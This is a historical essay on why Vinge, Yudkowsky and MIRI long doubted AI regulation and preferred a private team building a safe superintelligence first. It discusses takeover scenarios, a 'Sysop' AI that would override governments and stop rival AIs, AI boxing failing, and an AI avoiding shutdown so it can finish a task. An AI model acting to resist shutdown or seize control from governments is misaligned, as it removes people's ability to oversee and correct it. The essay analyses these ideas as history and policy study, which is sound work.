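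Yudkowsky's arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the numbers, which he offered only as an illustration. If *r* is the risk of going ahead, *f* the risk after a failed ban and *q* the chance that the ban works, a ban is safer whenever *q* is greater than 1 − *r*/*f*. With his figures of 20% for *r* and 60% for *f*, a ban would need more than a two-thirds chance of working. If *r* were 50% and *f* stayed the same, a chance just over one in six would be enough. If going ahead were as dangerous as a failed ban, a ban with any chance of success would be worth attempting.

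A person can believe for twenty-five years that a ban will probably fail and still come to favour one by growing more pessimistic about the alternative. This may well have happened to Yudkowsky, so his wish for a treaty is not evidence that he came to think treaties were easy to enforce.

These arguments may not have been what first persuaded him. He already opposed suppressing research in 1999, when he worried that regulation would spread. By 2001 he had new, more careful reasons for much the same conclusion, and they may be good reasons even though they came later.

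### How fast a takeoff is and how slow a legislature is

Speed was the other reason to doubt that laws could help. In *Singularity*, a message that Robin Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' list in September 1998, Vinge (1998) rated a "very hard takeoff" as the most probable outcome, ahead of no Singularity at all. In comments added to his 1993 essay in 2003, he wrote that foresight and planning might make a difference only if the takeoff was soft. He estimated that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours. He thought the worst kind would come from an arms race between two countries, with the equivalent of decades of spying squeezed into the last few hours. By 2005 his estimate for a hard takeoff was "perhaps less than 100 hours".

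No legislature works nearly this fast. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a nanotechnology bill in the US Senate on 16 January 2003, according to NIH's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. The Senate passed it on 18 November, the House passed it on 20 November, and the president signed it on 3 December. The process took 321 days, or about 7,700 hours. A 100-hour takeoff that began the morning Wyden introduced his bill would have ended on 20 January, more than ten months before the bill became law. Even the final stage, from the Senate's vote to the president's signature, took fifteen days.

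This law was easy to pass because it supported research instead of restricting it, and the House approved it by voice vote, without counting who was for and against. The European Union's AI Act, which does restrict companies, took much longer. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it came into force 1,198 days later, on 1 August 2024. If a takeoff had started on the day of the proposal, it would have been over within four days. Most of the Act's rules applied later still. ChatGPT came out while legislators were working on the Act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked.

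The comparison is less one-sided if a takeoff is slower. The LessWrong Wiki's definition of a hard takeoff includes one that lasts "months", and eleven months would have been just enough time to pass the nanotechnology act. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Nick Bostrom predicted that governments and other institutions would be able to react to a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

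Governments would not have time to write a law during a hard takeoff, but they could pass one beforehand, as cities pass fire regulations before fires start. Belief in a hard takeoff is therefore, on its own, a reason to lobby early.

A person who concludes that no law could help must also believe that nobody can identify the builders in advance and that nobody knows what rule to write. Vinge and Yudkowsky held versions of both beliefs. The belief about builders matters more, because a government that could find every project could order them all to stop, even if no official knew how to make an AI safe.

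### Finding the builders

Vinge thought that even the people who built a superintelligence might not realize they were doing so. In 1993 he imagined startled researchers explaining that their earlier models had all been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some settings. In 2005 he suggested that a hard takeoff might be the side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". In 1998 he thought superintelligence would most likely involve a great many small computers linked together, which would leave a licensing authority with no specific developer to license.

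Yet he also expected the first self-aware machines to need hardware much more powerful than the human brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. On that view, the few owners of the largest computers should have been able to build a superintelligence some years before anyone else.

Yudkowsky's circle thought a lack of insight was the main obstacle to building AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which faster hardware alone would not solve, and that by the time someone solved it, there might be a glut of computers to run the software on. If so, a few people could do the decisive work in their heads and on ordinary machines, leaving inspectors nothing to look for. Yudkowsky had once seen no possible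 way to achieve relinquishment, but he and his colleagues now called a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce" and listed methods of international cooperation among the subjects worth studying.

Governments could already write rules about computing power. During the 1990s the United States restricted the export of computers above a certain speed. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the restrictions for some countries, and the government raised the limit. The example supports both sides of the argument about legal control, because officials had found a property of computers they could measure, but within a few years the machines they were worried about were on sale in shops. Neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky mentioned the export rules, the nearest existing case of legal control, when he dismissed bans.

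By 2026 it has become possible to identify the leading builders. The companies with the most capable systems train them in data centres that cost billions of dollars, hold tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and can use as much electricity as a city. Nobody can hide such a building from satellites or from the electricity supplier. A few firms design most of the chips, and a single Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced ones. The use of specialised chips also weakens Yudkowsky's objection that computers are too widely useful to restrict, because a government can now treat these chips differently from the ones in phones and laptops, as several proposals for chip controls would do.

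A lone builder may still get there later, though. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing, on top of any fall in the price of chips. If the cost of matching a $1 billion system fell threefold every year, it would reach $1 million in a little over six years. If it fell sixfold every year, it would take less than four. At Yudkowsky's rate of halving every two years, it would take about twenty. Once a developer has published a model for download, others can also run and modify it for far less than it cost to train.

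Limits on large data centres would therefore work for some years and then gradually stop working, unless governments kept lowering them to cover much smaller machines. Yudkowsky's sequence of states, factions and individuals still describes this quite well, but he was wrong to leave out the long early stage when only a few very rich organisations can build the most capable systems. During that stage, a law could reach all of them if their governments agreed.

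### Knowing what rule to write

Yudkowsky's view on this premise has held up better. The problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, now called alignment, remains unsolved for superintelligence, so there is no working design that legislators could order companies to use.

Inspecting a design has also become harder than he expected. In 2001 he thought it would be possible, though not easy, to verify that a project had used particular features of his theory, because programmers would have built them in deliberately. Today's developers train a large network on data and then try to discover what it has learned. They can show an inspector every number in the network but can't say what its goals are. So a government can now measure the computing that goes into a system far more easily than it can judge the result.

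Yudkowsky had also predicted that growing computing power would eventually make AI much easier to build than to make Friendly. This has happened in the sense that companies can build very capable systems, but nobody can guarantee how a much more capable one would behave. He hoped that the smartest researchers would still be ahead at that point, but warned that money might matter more. Building a leading system now takes both talent and money.

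Legislators have responded by regulating what can be checked. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A court can verify most of this. Obeying the rules doesn't guarantee a safe AI, so the act would fail the second of Yudkowsky's two conditions. But it doesn't require companies to build anything like Asimov's Laws into their systems, which was the mistake he most expected.

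A ban on building superintelligence comes closer to meeting both conditions. Inspectors can check for very large training runs, at least while builders need them, and people who obey the ban will not create an unfriendly AI. The ban requires no theory of Friendliness, so it appeals especially to those who think alignment is a long way off. But it does not stop a government that refuses to obey, and better inspection would only let other governments know that this government was going ahead.

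## The plan to build a safe superintelligence first, with a small private team

Instead of lobbying, Yudkowsky began working out in 1999 how a small group of programmers could build a superintelligence themselves. It would then deal with the other dangers, including AIs that other people might build. If the programmers succeeded, nobody would need to persuade governments to act.

### From open source to a private team

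On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, told the Extropians' list that his plan was online, and that the target date was 2010 if work started soon. At this point he feared a war fought with nanotechnology more than he feared AI. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, chose 2010 as the probable deadline for getting AI working before someone used nanotechnology to sterilise the Earth, and thought 2005 would be better. The plan ran roughly like this:

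1. Write a programming language called Flare and a basic AI framework called Aicore, and give both away.
2. Persuade businesses to use Aicore for finding bugs and cutting the cost of software. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so they had good reason to try it.
3. Let those businesses and a large number of volunteers improve it, as they had improved the free operating system Linux.
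4. Use the results to build a seed AI, rent a supercomputer and run it.

Yudkowsky wanted open-source development because it would be fast. He thought a closed team would spend all its money on writing and debugging basic tools, while a good idea in an open project would attract more programmers. He guessed that $100,000 to $1 million would pay for the first one or two projects, and that $100 million to $1 billion would definitely be enough to reach the Singularity.

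By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note to the open-source plan saying that the Singularity Institute, founded the previous July, did not currently intend to follow it. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might need fewer resources. He gave no other reason in the note, such as a danger in publishing the code of a powerful AI, and he kept the old plan as a fallback.

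### Government as an obstacle

In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky treated government mostly as a source of trouble. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley, supercomputer companies that would "turn a blind eye" if they didn't believe in the project, and no interference from politicians. He expected many people to react badly to the Singularity, and wanted his side to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the regulations if they passed. He suggested keeping copies of all the work offshore and preparing to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. The programmers might have to go underground and send in their code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program on many people's computers over the internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

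These precautions show that he thought laws could have some effect. He considered a complete, enforceable ban unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but he thought smaller laws could drive an open project out of the country. The precautions also illustrate his later argument that a ban would only move the work elsewhere, since he was preparing to escape one himself.

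Yudkowsky's plan allowed for lobbying only at its best-funded stage. With $100 million or more, the institute could "meddle" in things such as government hearings on biotechnology, and a sister organisation could handle political lobbying. He believed that nonprofits lost their status if they lobbied, although US law allows charities a limited amount. None of this lobbying was meant to produce an AI safety law.

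Yudkowsky distrusted political control inside his own organisation too. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready and the institute's directors lose their nerve, or start demanding Asimov's Laws. He wanted to leave the AI's goals to the engineers who understood it best, and thought that even a vote of the whole planet probably wouldn't help. If the institute's supporters could vote on the goals, he asked, why shouldn't the government decide them? His main safeguard was to let the staff resign and take the code with them. That would protect good engineers from a bad board but do nothing about engineers who were wrong. He accepted that the engineers might make mistakes, but thought political control would be worse.

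### Speeding up the right technology

In 2001 Yudkowsky turned this approach into his general policy of selective support, which meant speeding up the technology he wanted to arrive first. It appealed to him because it works on a small scale. One more researcher on Friendly AI might help a little, while a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power. The institute ran its own project and also tried to persuade other projects to adopt its theory.

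The plan required a careful team to keep up with careless ones. Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. If so, a careful project would take up to eleven years to do what a careless one could do in ten, and he thought differences in money and talent would usually matter more than that delay.

The careful team would also have to stop and check its work. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that counts the improvements it has made since its programmers last looked. At 50,000 it stops trying to improve itself and calls them. If it still reaches 51,000, it goes into stasis until they arrive. But he added that a team with only a short lead would have to improve its AI quickly, or a project that ignored Friendliness might overtake it. A rule that made every project pause would therefore have helped the careful team, if someone could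 enforce it. He did not consider such a rule, probably because he had already decided that nobody could enforce one.

### Who would decide what the AI wanted

Yudkowsky thought a successful Friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system. It would leave people alone unless they tried to harm someone, and it would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. It would do much of what a world government might do, though no legislature would have created it.

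Its goals would have to come from somewhere. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed taking them from everyone alive. He used the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should take account of what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would do something similar for all of humanity:

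1. It models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree. A strong, clear preference of 10% might cancel out a weak, muddled one of 60%.
4. It acts on that agreement, perhaps by replacing itself with something people would like better, and leaves open the questions on which they disagree.

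The programmers, whom Yudkowsky called "ordinary shmucks", would get no larger vote than anyone else. They could switch the AI off but not steer it. They might also appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try again, but Yudkowsky would allow perhaps three attempts in all. He thought a team that needed more was incompetent even if it saved the world. Choosing among three results would give the programmers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future, compared with 4 bits for choosing among sixteen.

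A libertarian correspondent worried that the AI might let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky admitted that it might, but still refused to build libertarianism into it. He said he had once wanted to rule out even the slightest interference without consent, but was no longer sure. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he repeated that the programmers should not give the AI their own favourite ideas, "like libertarianism or socialism". This is further evidence that his politics did not dictate his plan, since a convinced libertarian would surely have been tempted to build libertarianism in.

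Coherent extrapolated volition was a serious attempt to limit the power of the people who would build the AI. But Yudkowsky conceded that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The builders would have chosen whose wishes to count and how to extrapolate them, and nobody else would have agreed to the procedure beforehand.

He also thought arguing about such questions was a waste of time until someone had solved the technical problems. He wrote that people feel they are making progress when they shout about politics because their instincts evolved in tribes of about two hundred. To discourage these arguments, he began charging members of the SL4 list who wanted to speculate about what the AI would do. A $10 donation to the institute bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity. Anyone could still point out a problem or discuss the technical side for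 free.

### Why money looked easier than politics

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation for avoiding politics in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the draft of that chapter, sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- **Unanimous** strategies fail if even a small group refuses. Giving up a technology altogether usually needs this much cooperation.
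- **Majority** strategies need most of some large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. Slowing a dangerous technology down is an example.
- **Local** strategies need enough talent, determination and money in one place. Speeding up a good technology is an example.

He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than achieving global political change. He thought, as he had in 2001, that political movements were too slow. He said they look easier than they are because history books leave out most of the ones that failed.

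He thought laws might help if AI improved slowly and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Laws could, for example, make researchers report their safety methods publicly, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. But he thought sudden jumps in intelligence were more likely, and in that case the first AI to pass some threshold might determine the whole outcome. A law would then fail if even one project in a hundred broke it. So he prepared for a sudden jump, and reasoned that the technical work would still be useful if progress was slow.

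His comparison between money and politics is less convincing than it looks because raising the money is only the first step. The team must then solve the problem before anyone else builds a superintelligence. Suppose it has a 50% chance of raising the money, a 20% chance of then finding a solution and a 20% chance of finishing first. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%, so a treaty with a 3% chance of working would be more likely to succeed. These numbers are made up, but Yudkowsky offered none of his own for the later steps.

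A local strategy needs no one's permission, so a team that would end the world can pursue it as freely as one that would save it, and each may believe that it is the careful one. OpenAI's founders in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021 both argued that people who cared about safety should be among the leaders in building powerful AI. Their organizations then became two of the competitors that a small nonprofit would have had to beat.

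### How secret the plan was

Anyone could read the plan on the web, including the parts about evading the law. Yudkowsky also wanted his safety theory to spread as widely as possible, because another project might finish first. In 2004 he said he had a responsibility to describe what he would do with a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky was careful about publicity. He thought articles for newcomers could leave out the most startling ideas, as long as they contained nothing false and readers who later learned the whole story would not feel deceived. In 2000 he wrote "I think maybe we should" about reaching the Singularity without it ever becoming a "public policy" issue, if his side could do so. He doubted it could, because somebody else would spread the idea.

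In 2000 Yudkowsky was not worried about other people misusing the designs for the AI. He thought anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help would also be bright enough to choose a sensible course. He even wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries, because he thought secrets usually helped only the people who kept them. Once the institute dropped open source, it was free to keep its code to itself, but Yudkowsky went on publishing theory. His 2004 essay explained what he wanted the AI to do but not how to build it.

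Members of the Extropians' list argued about the private approach in October 2000. Brian Atkins, one of the institute's founders, did not see how a government could stop dangerous software without watching every line of code every hacker typed. Hal Finney, a programmer, thought progress would be slow enough for the public to debate AI long before it became superhuman, and that governments might well restrict research. Samantha Atkins wanted AI to arrive gradually, as tools that helped people with their own work, so that trust could grow. She thought that "building an SI [superintelligence] in the basement" and then surprising the world with it would create the most fear and the greatest chance of a really bad outcome.

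She wasn't accusing the institute of hiding its theory, since a team can publish all its ideas and still surprise everyone on the day it switches the machine on. Four years later she asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting a solution from outside. He replied that the institute's programmers and donors were human too, so humanity would still be solving its own problem, "if on a highly abstract level". He explained who would deserve the credit, but not why so few people should be allowed to act for everyone else.

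Bill Hibbard put the political objection more bluntly in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). On 10 May 2006, three days before a Singularity conference at Stanford University, he asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked how anyone would enforce its design except through government.

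Yudkowsky's published work already contained most of an answer, and Hibbard had understood the plan correctly. The institute hoped to finish first, and its superintelligence would then stop other people from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky would have denied that this meant taking over the world, because he used that phrase for programmers who kept control, and these programmers would give it up. But whatever one calls the plan, governments would have lost their power to overrule the superintelligence, perhaps within days.

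### How the plan ended

Yudkowsky lost confidence in his own readiness well before the 2010 target date. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described realising that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code". This was hard to admit because the public and other AI researchers respected people who had programmers at work or at least said they were ready to start.

By then he wanted a guarantee that the AI would keep its values through a billion successive changes to itself. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting those values, about a thousand changes would do damage, so the AI would almost certainly go wrong. For even a 90% chance that the values survive every change, the failure rate per change must be about one in ten billion. Nobody can establish that by testing, so the institute needed something closer to a mathematical proof, which nobody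 knew how to produce.

The basic plan survived. In October 2013, according to *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them. His next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook, so he was still trying to publish. His 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, had meanwhile become a distant goal. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, recommends it only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

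In November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would keep results inside the institute unless they decided there was a good reason to release them. Soares worried that ideas for understanding AI might also help others build it faster. He also wanted researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. The policy was nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view in 2000. It also meant that outsiders could no longer judge whether the research was going well.

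In December 2020 MIRI reported that the work it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. On April Fools' Day 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time and should at least try to die with dignity. Despite the date, he left little doubt that he was serious. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

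### Whether the plan caused the neglect of government

The dates give some support to the idea that Yudkowsky ignored government because he had a project to protect. His notes show that he first saw a complete path to the Singularity on 28 April 1999. By that September he was arguing against suppressing research, and in 2001 he published his detailed case against regulation. Both came after he had something he wanted to build, which may have made it easier for him to find reasons to keep officials out.

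But Vinge had no such project, and he had already concluded in 1993 that no ban could work. Samantha Atkins disliked the idea of a secretive basement project, but she did not ask for a law either. In the message where she objected to the project, she called a ban on AI research extremely unlikely and wrote that it would be foolish to throw out all AI for fear of superintelligence. The institute's plan can't explain why people who opposed it, or had nothing to do with it, were just as unwilling to call for regulation.

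Doubt about government therefore probably came first, and the plan strengthened it among the few people who worked on it. They already expected little from politicians, and now they also had a reason to keep them away. The plan also gave people who feared extinction an alternative to a treaty that would probably fail, at least until they gave up on the plan. Yudkowsky's career fits this quite well, although he did not publicly call for an international ban until March 2023, more than two years after MIRI reported that its research was going badly.

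## The AI winter and what governments knew

In the 1990s an official who wanted to regulate superintelligence would have found little to regulate. No program came close to general intelligence, and few of the experts a government might have consulted expected one soon. AI had also just disappointed one of its biggest backers, the US military. The people who feared superintelligence may have kept away from governments simply because they expected officials to dismiss their concerns.

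### How AI lost its money and its reputation

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the American military's more speculative research, began a programme called Strategic Computing. It planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and on computers fast enough to run it. DARPA promised the army a vehicle that could drive itself, the air force an assistant that could talk with a fighter pilot, and the navy a system for managing battles. By the end of 1985 the programme had spent about $100 million and had 92 projects under way at 60 institutions.

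In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over the DARPA office that funded most of this work. Much of it involved expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Schwartz thought them little more than clever programming and cut AI funding severely. Strategic Computing still spent about a billion dollars by 1993, but a growing share went to faster computers.

Private money disappeared at about the same time. Companies had been buying special computers to run AI programs, but this market, worth around half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 when cheaper ordinary machines could do the same work. Japan ended its Fifth Generation project in 1992, after spending more than 50 billion yen without getting the reasoning machines it had hoped for. For years afterwards, many researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and told funders they worked on machine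 learning or informatics.

By 2000 AI did some narrow tasks well. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but could only play chess. Banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and in 1999 NASA briefly let a program run a spacecraft. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had sold speech-recognition software, told Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) that a typical speech-recognition program in 1985 cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training from its user. In 2000 it cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. Kurzweil rated its accuracy "poor" in 1985 and "good" in 2000.

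In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. An official who had read Vinge's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 and then saw that result could reasonably have set the forecast aside.

Governments never stopped paying for AI, though. During the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used an AI program to plan troop and equipment movements, and DARPA later said that the savings had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. In 2003 DARPA began funding an office assistant that would learn from its user, work that later led to Apple's Siri. So some officials knew the field well and had some control over it, because they chose which projects to fund. They wanted useful tools, and hardly any took an interest in machines cleverer than people.

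The AI winter was a good reason not to ask for a ban or a licensing system. A legislature has to define what it forbids, and in 2000 a definition wide enough to cover the beginnings of a seed AI would also have covered a lot of harmless software. But a government would not have needed such a definition to commission a study, provide a little research money or tell an official to watch for warning signs. Congress considered requests for roughly this kind of action in 2003.

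### A question at a nanotechnology hearing

On 9 April 2003 the Science Committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on how nanotechnology might affect society. The committee was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research, and Bill Joy's article in *Wired* had partly prompted the hearing. The four witnesses included Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the co-founder of the Foresight Institute, which was lobbying for Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The other two, Vicki Colvin and Langdon Winner, did not belong to the circle. Colvin ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, and Winner was a political scientist who had long criticised the way Americans adopt new technologies.

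Brad Sherman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, asked each witness how long it would be until artificial intelligence surpassed human intelligence. *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the House Science Committee's official summary, records answers of 25 to 45 years, or between 2028 and 2048. Winner said he hoped it would never happen. Kurzweil added that the aim of nanotechnology was to enhance people, not to create a successor species.

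These dates were later than Vinge's, but still within the lifetimes of most people in the room. Sherman was still quoting a version of the answers years later. Around fifteen members of the committee attended, and most asked questions, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). None of the others seems to have followed up on Sherman's questions, although Chris Bell of Texas asked Colvin whether nanotechnologists were trying to create a successor species. She told him that the researchers should work out what was scientifically possible, and that she found the stories about self-replicating machines untenable.

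### What the witnesses advised

In his written testimony, Kurzweil expected "strong" AI, at human level and beyond, to bring "grave new dangers" as well as great benefits. He said he often defended Joy against people who thought Joy's scenarios were impossible. But he rejected Joy's remedy, for reasons much like Yudkowsky's. He argued that nanotechnology was advancing through hundreds of separate projects, each with its own commercial purpose, so a government could give it up only by giving up nearly all technology. That would take a totalitarian state, and the work would continue underground among the least responsible people.

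Kurzweil recommended software as a model. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through. But programmers kept improving their defences as attackers found ways round them, and viruses remained only a nuisance. He pointed out that this had happened without regulation of the industry or certification of programmers. Medicine was heavily regulated, and he worried that its rules would slow down work on defences against engineered diseases without slowing down terrorists.

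The comparison works only if people can learn from the early attacks. After a virus wipes a thousand hard drives, programmers can still study it. Kurzweil expected an objection of this kind and replied that people would respond far more seriously to a threat that could kill on a large scale, as they had since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He is probably right about a threat that kills thousands, but a more serious response doesn't help against one that kills everybody the first time, or against a program that is better at finding weaknesses than the people defending against it.

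Kurzweil did support some rules. He favored "fine-grained relinquishment", such as a promise by nanotechnologists not to build devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He thought protection would also need oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and he wanted 3% to 5% of the nanotechnology budget to go to ethical, legal and social questions. This advice would have given a committee a fairly clear idea of how to treat self-copying machines but almost nothing to apply to AI, for which he proposed no equivalent rule.

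Peterson's written testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), does not discuss AI, but her argument about delay applies to it quite well. She said her side had examined moratoria and bans more than a decade earlier and found them infeasible, because law-abiding countries would only give others the lead. She also argued that waiting would make a project harder to monitor. In 2003 a serious attempt to build factories out of molecules would have had to be large, so inspectors could easily have found it. As the general tools improved, smaller groups in more places would be able to do the same work. She therefore wanted the democracies to start a large, fast, open project soon, in a place where everyone concerned could monitor it, alongside research into verifying arms control.

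Yudkowsky had said something similar about cheap computers, but had concluded that a private team should build superintelligence first. Peterson had the same worry but gave governments a central role. Her example shows that someone could believe a ban would fail, want the technology quickly, and still ask Congress for something that might make the world safer. Her immediate request was for a panel of unbiased physicists to judge whether the technology was feasible. A similar review of superintelligence would have cost little, and the AI winter would not have ruled it out, since the reason to hold such a review is that people are unsure whether something can be built.

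Winner was the only witness who attacked the idea that nanotechnology was inevitable. In an abridged version of his testimony, published that May in NetFuture (2003), a newsletter about technology and responsibility, he called claims of inevitability a "clever ploy" by promoters. If a change is bound to happen, he argued, people who have only just heard of it have no reason to offer an opinion. His point also applies well to the singularity, which its believers tended to present as unstoppable. In doing so, those who expected officials to be indifferent gave them part of the reason to be. Winner proposed that panels of ordinary citizens study the issues and advise the government.

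### What Congress did with the advice

The House bill, which passed on 7 May, four weeks after the hearing, included the citizens' panels. Winner wrote two days later that this had happened "much to everybody's surprise". He was a professor with no lobbying organisation of his own, and the modest suggestion he made at one hearing later became part of the law.

Proposals to reserve money did worse. Sherman and Bell asked the committee to set aside 5% of the research funds, the share Colvin had recommended, for studying social and ethical effects. The committee voted this down, as The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported. Sherman told his colleagues that the technology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear weapons". Some members had little patience with the subject. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had told the witnesses that bureaucracies were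 good only at "transforming pure energy into solid waste", and that citizens' panels would give a platform to the nuts they were trying to overcome.

The vote may have mattered less than Sherman thought. The House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been $118 million, or about $39 million a year. The director of the government's existing nanotechnology programme said it was already spending $35 million on social and educational implications in 2003 and planned to spend $40 million in 2004. His figures aren't quite comparable with the 5%, since they included education. Nobody proposed to reserve any of either sum for AI.

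The nanotechnology act did mention superhuman AI, however. It required the president to set up a national programme, one of whose duties was to make sure that researchers considered ethical, legal, environmental and social concerns. Congress included among these concerns the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The wording is so close to Sherman's question that he probably contributed to it.

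To meet this duty, the programme had to start a research programme on such concerns, make its research centres work on them, combine that work with the technical research as far as possible, and hold regular public discussions, with Winner's citizens' panels as one option. A separate section ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to do a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The last of the six subjects Congress listed for the study was the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

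A clause in an American law of December 2003 required officials to consider that machines might become more intelligent than people. The clause covered AI only where nanotechnology helped to build it, so it did not apply to a team writing a seed AI on ordinary computers. It also gave officials no power to stop or inspect anything.

There is no sign that the clause led to a study of superhuman AI, or to any spending on one. The general instruction did have results. In 2005 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave several million dollars each to new centres for the study of nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In its 2006 review, the National Research Council discussed responsible development mostly in terms of health, safety and the environment. Nanoparticles were already on sale and might be poisonous, so it was natural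 to begin with them.

The act also made neglect hard to notice. Officials had to tell Congress each year how much they had spent on social concerns, but they could give one total for all of them. A programme that spent $40 million on the effects of nanoparticles and nothing on superintelligence would have reported the same figure as one that split the money equally between the two. The clause was still in the act when Congress last amended it, in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out.

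### Sherman after 2003

Sherman kept talking about the subject for more than twenty years, often comparing it with nuclear weapons. Einstein had warned President Roosevelt in 1939, six years before the United States used the bomb. Sherman told The Hill in 2003 that "this time the Einsteins out there owe us more" than six years' notice, which was a clear invitation to anyone who believed they had such a warning to give.

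In 2005 Sherman told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that computer engineers were about three decades away from a self-aware machine far more intelligent than people. He set out his views more fully in *Engineered Intelligence* (2007, updated 2013), a speech to a healthcare conference, where he described the same feedback loop as Good had in 1965. He recalled that the experts at the hearing had agreed on roughly 25 years, though that was actually the lowest of their answers.

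Sherman was less afraid of intelligence than of what he called ambition, meaning both an instinct to survive and a wish to affect the world. His washing machine didn't seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did, and he thought a very intelligent computer might be like the washing machine. He had therefore urged DARPA to make its systems as useful as possible while avoiding self-awareness, or at least ambition. He did not think keeping a dangerous machine in a box would be enough, because some people would let it out "in return for a good stock tip".

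The distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to maintain. Even without a survival instinct, an AI told to finish a long task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task if it is off. Still, Sherman had arrived at a recognisable version of the problem Yudkowsky was working on, and had taken it to DARPA, which funded much of the field. He doesn't say whether DARPA changed anything as a result.

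He was also at least as worried about genetic engineering. He thought DNA was "inherently ambitious", since creatures that did not try to survive had died out, and he liked to alarm audiences by describing a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain that would beat their grandchildren on the law school entrance test. In 2008, as chair of a House subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, he held a hearing on whether countries would regulate such technologies together or begin a new arms race. The hearing's title mentioned genetics and human modification, but not AI. An AI specialist would have had to compete with geneticists for his attention, though he was plainly willing to listen to both.

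By June 2026 Congressman Sherman had introduced a bill of his own. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from his office, describes federal research grants and a new programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers would look for ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-copying, and to prevent these traits. Sherman's staff wrote the bill in consultation with Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that had once hoped to finish its work before governments noticed. Soares had recently published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

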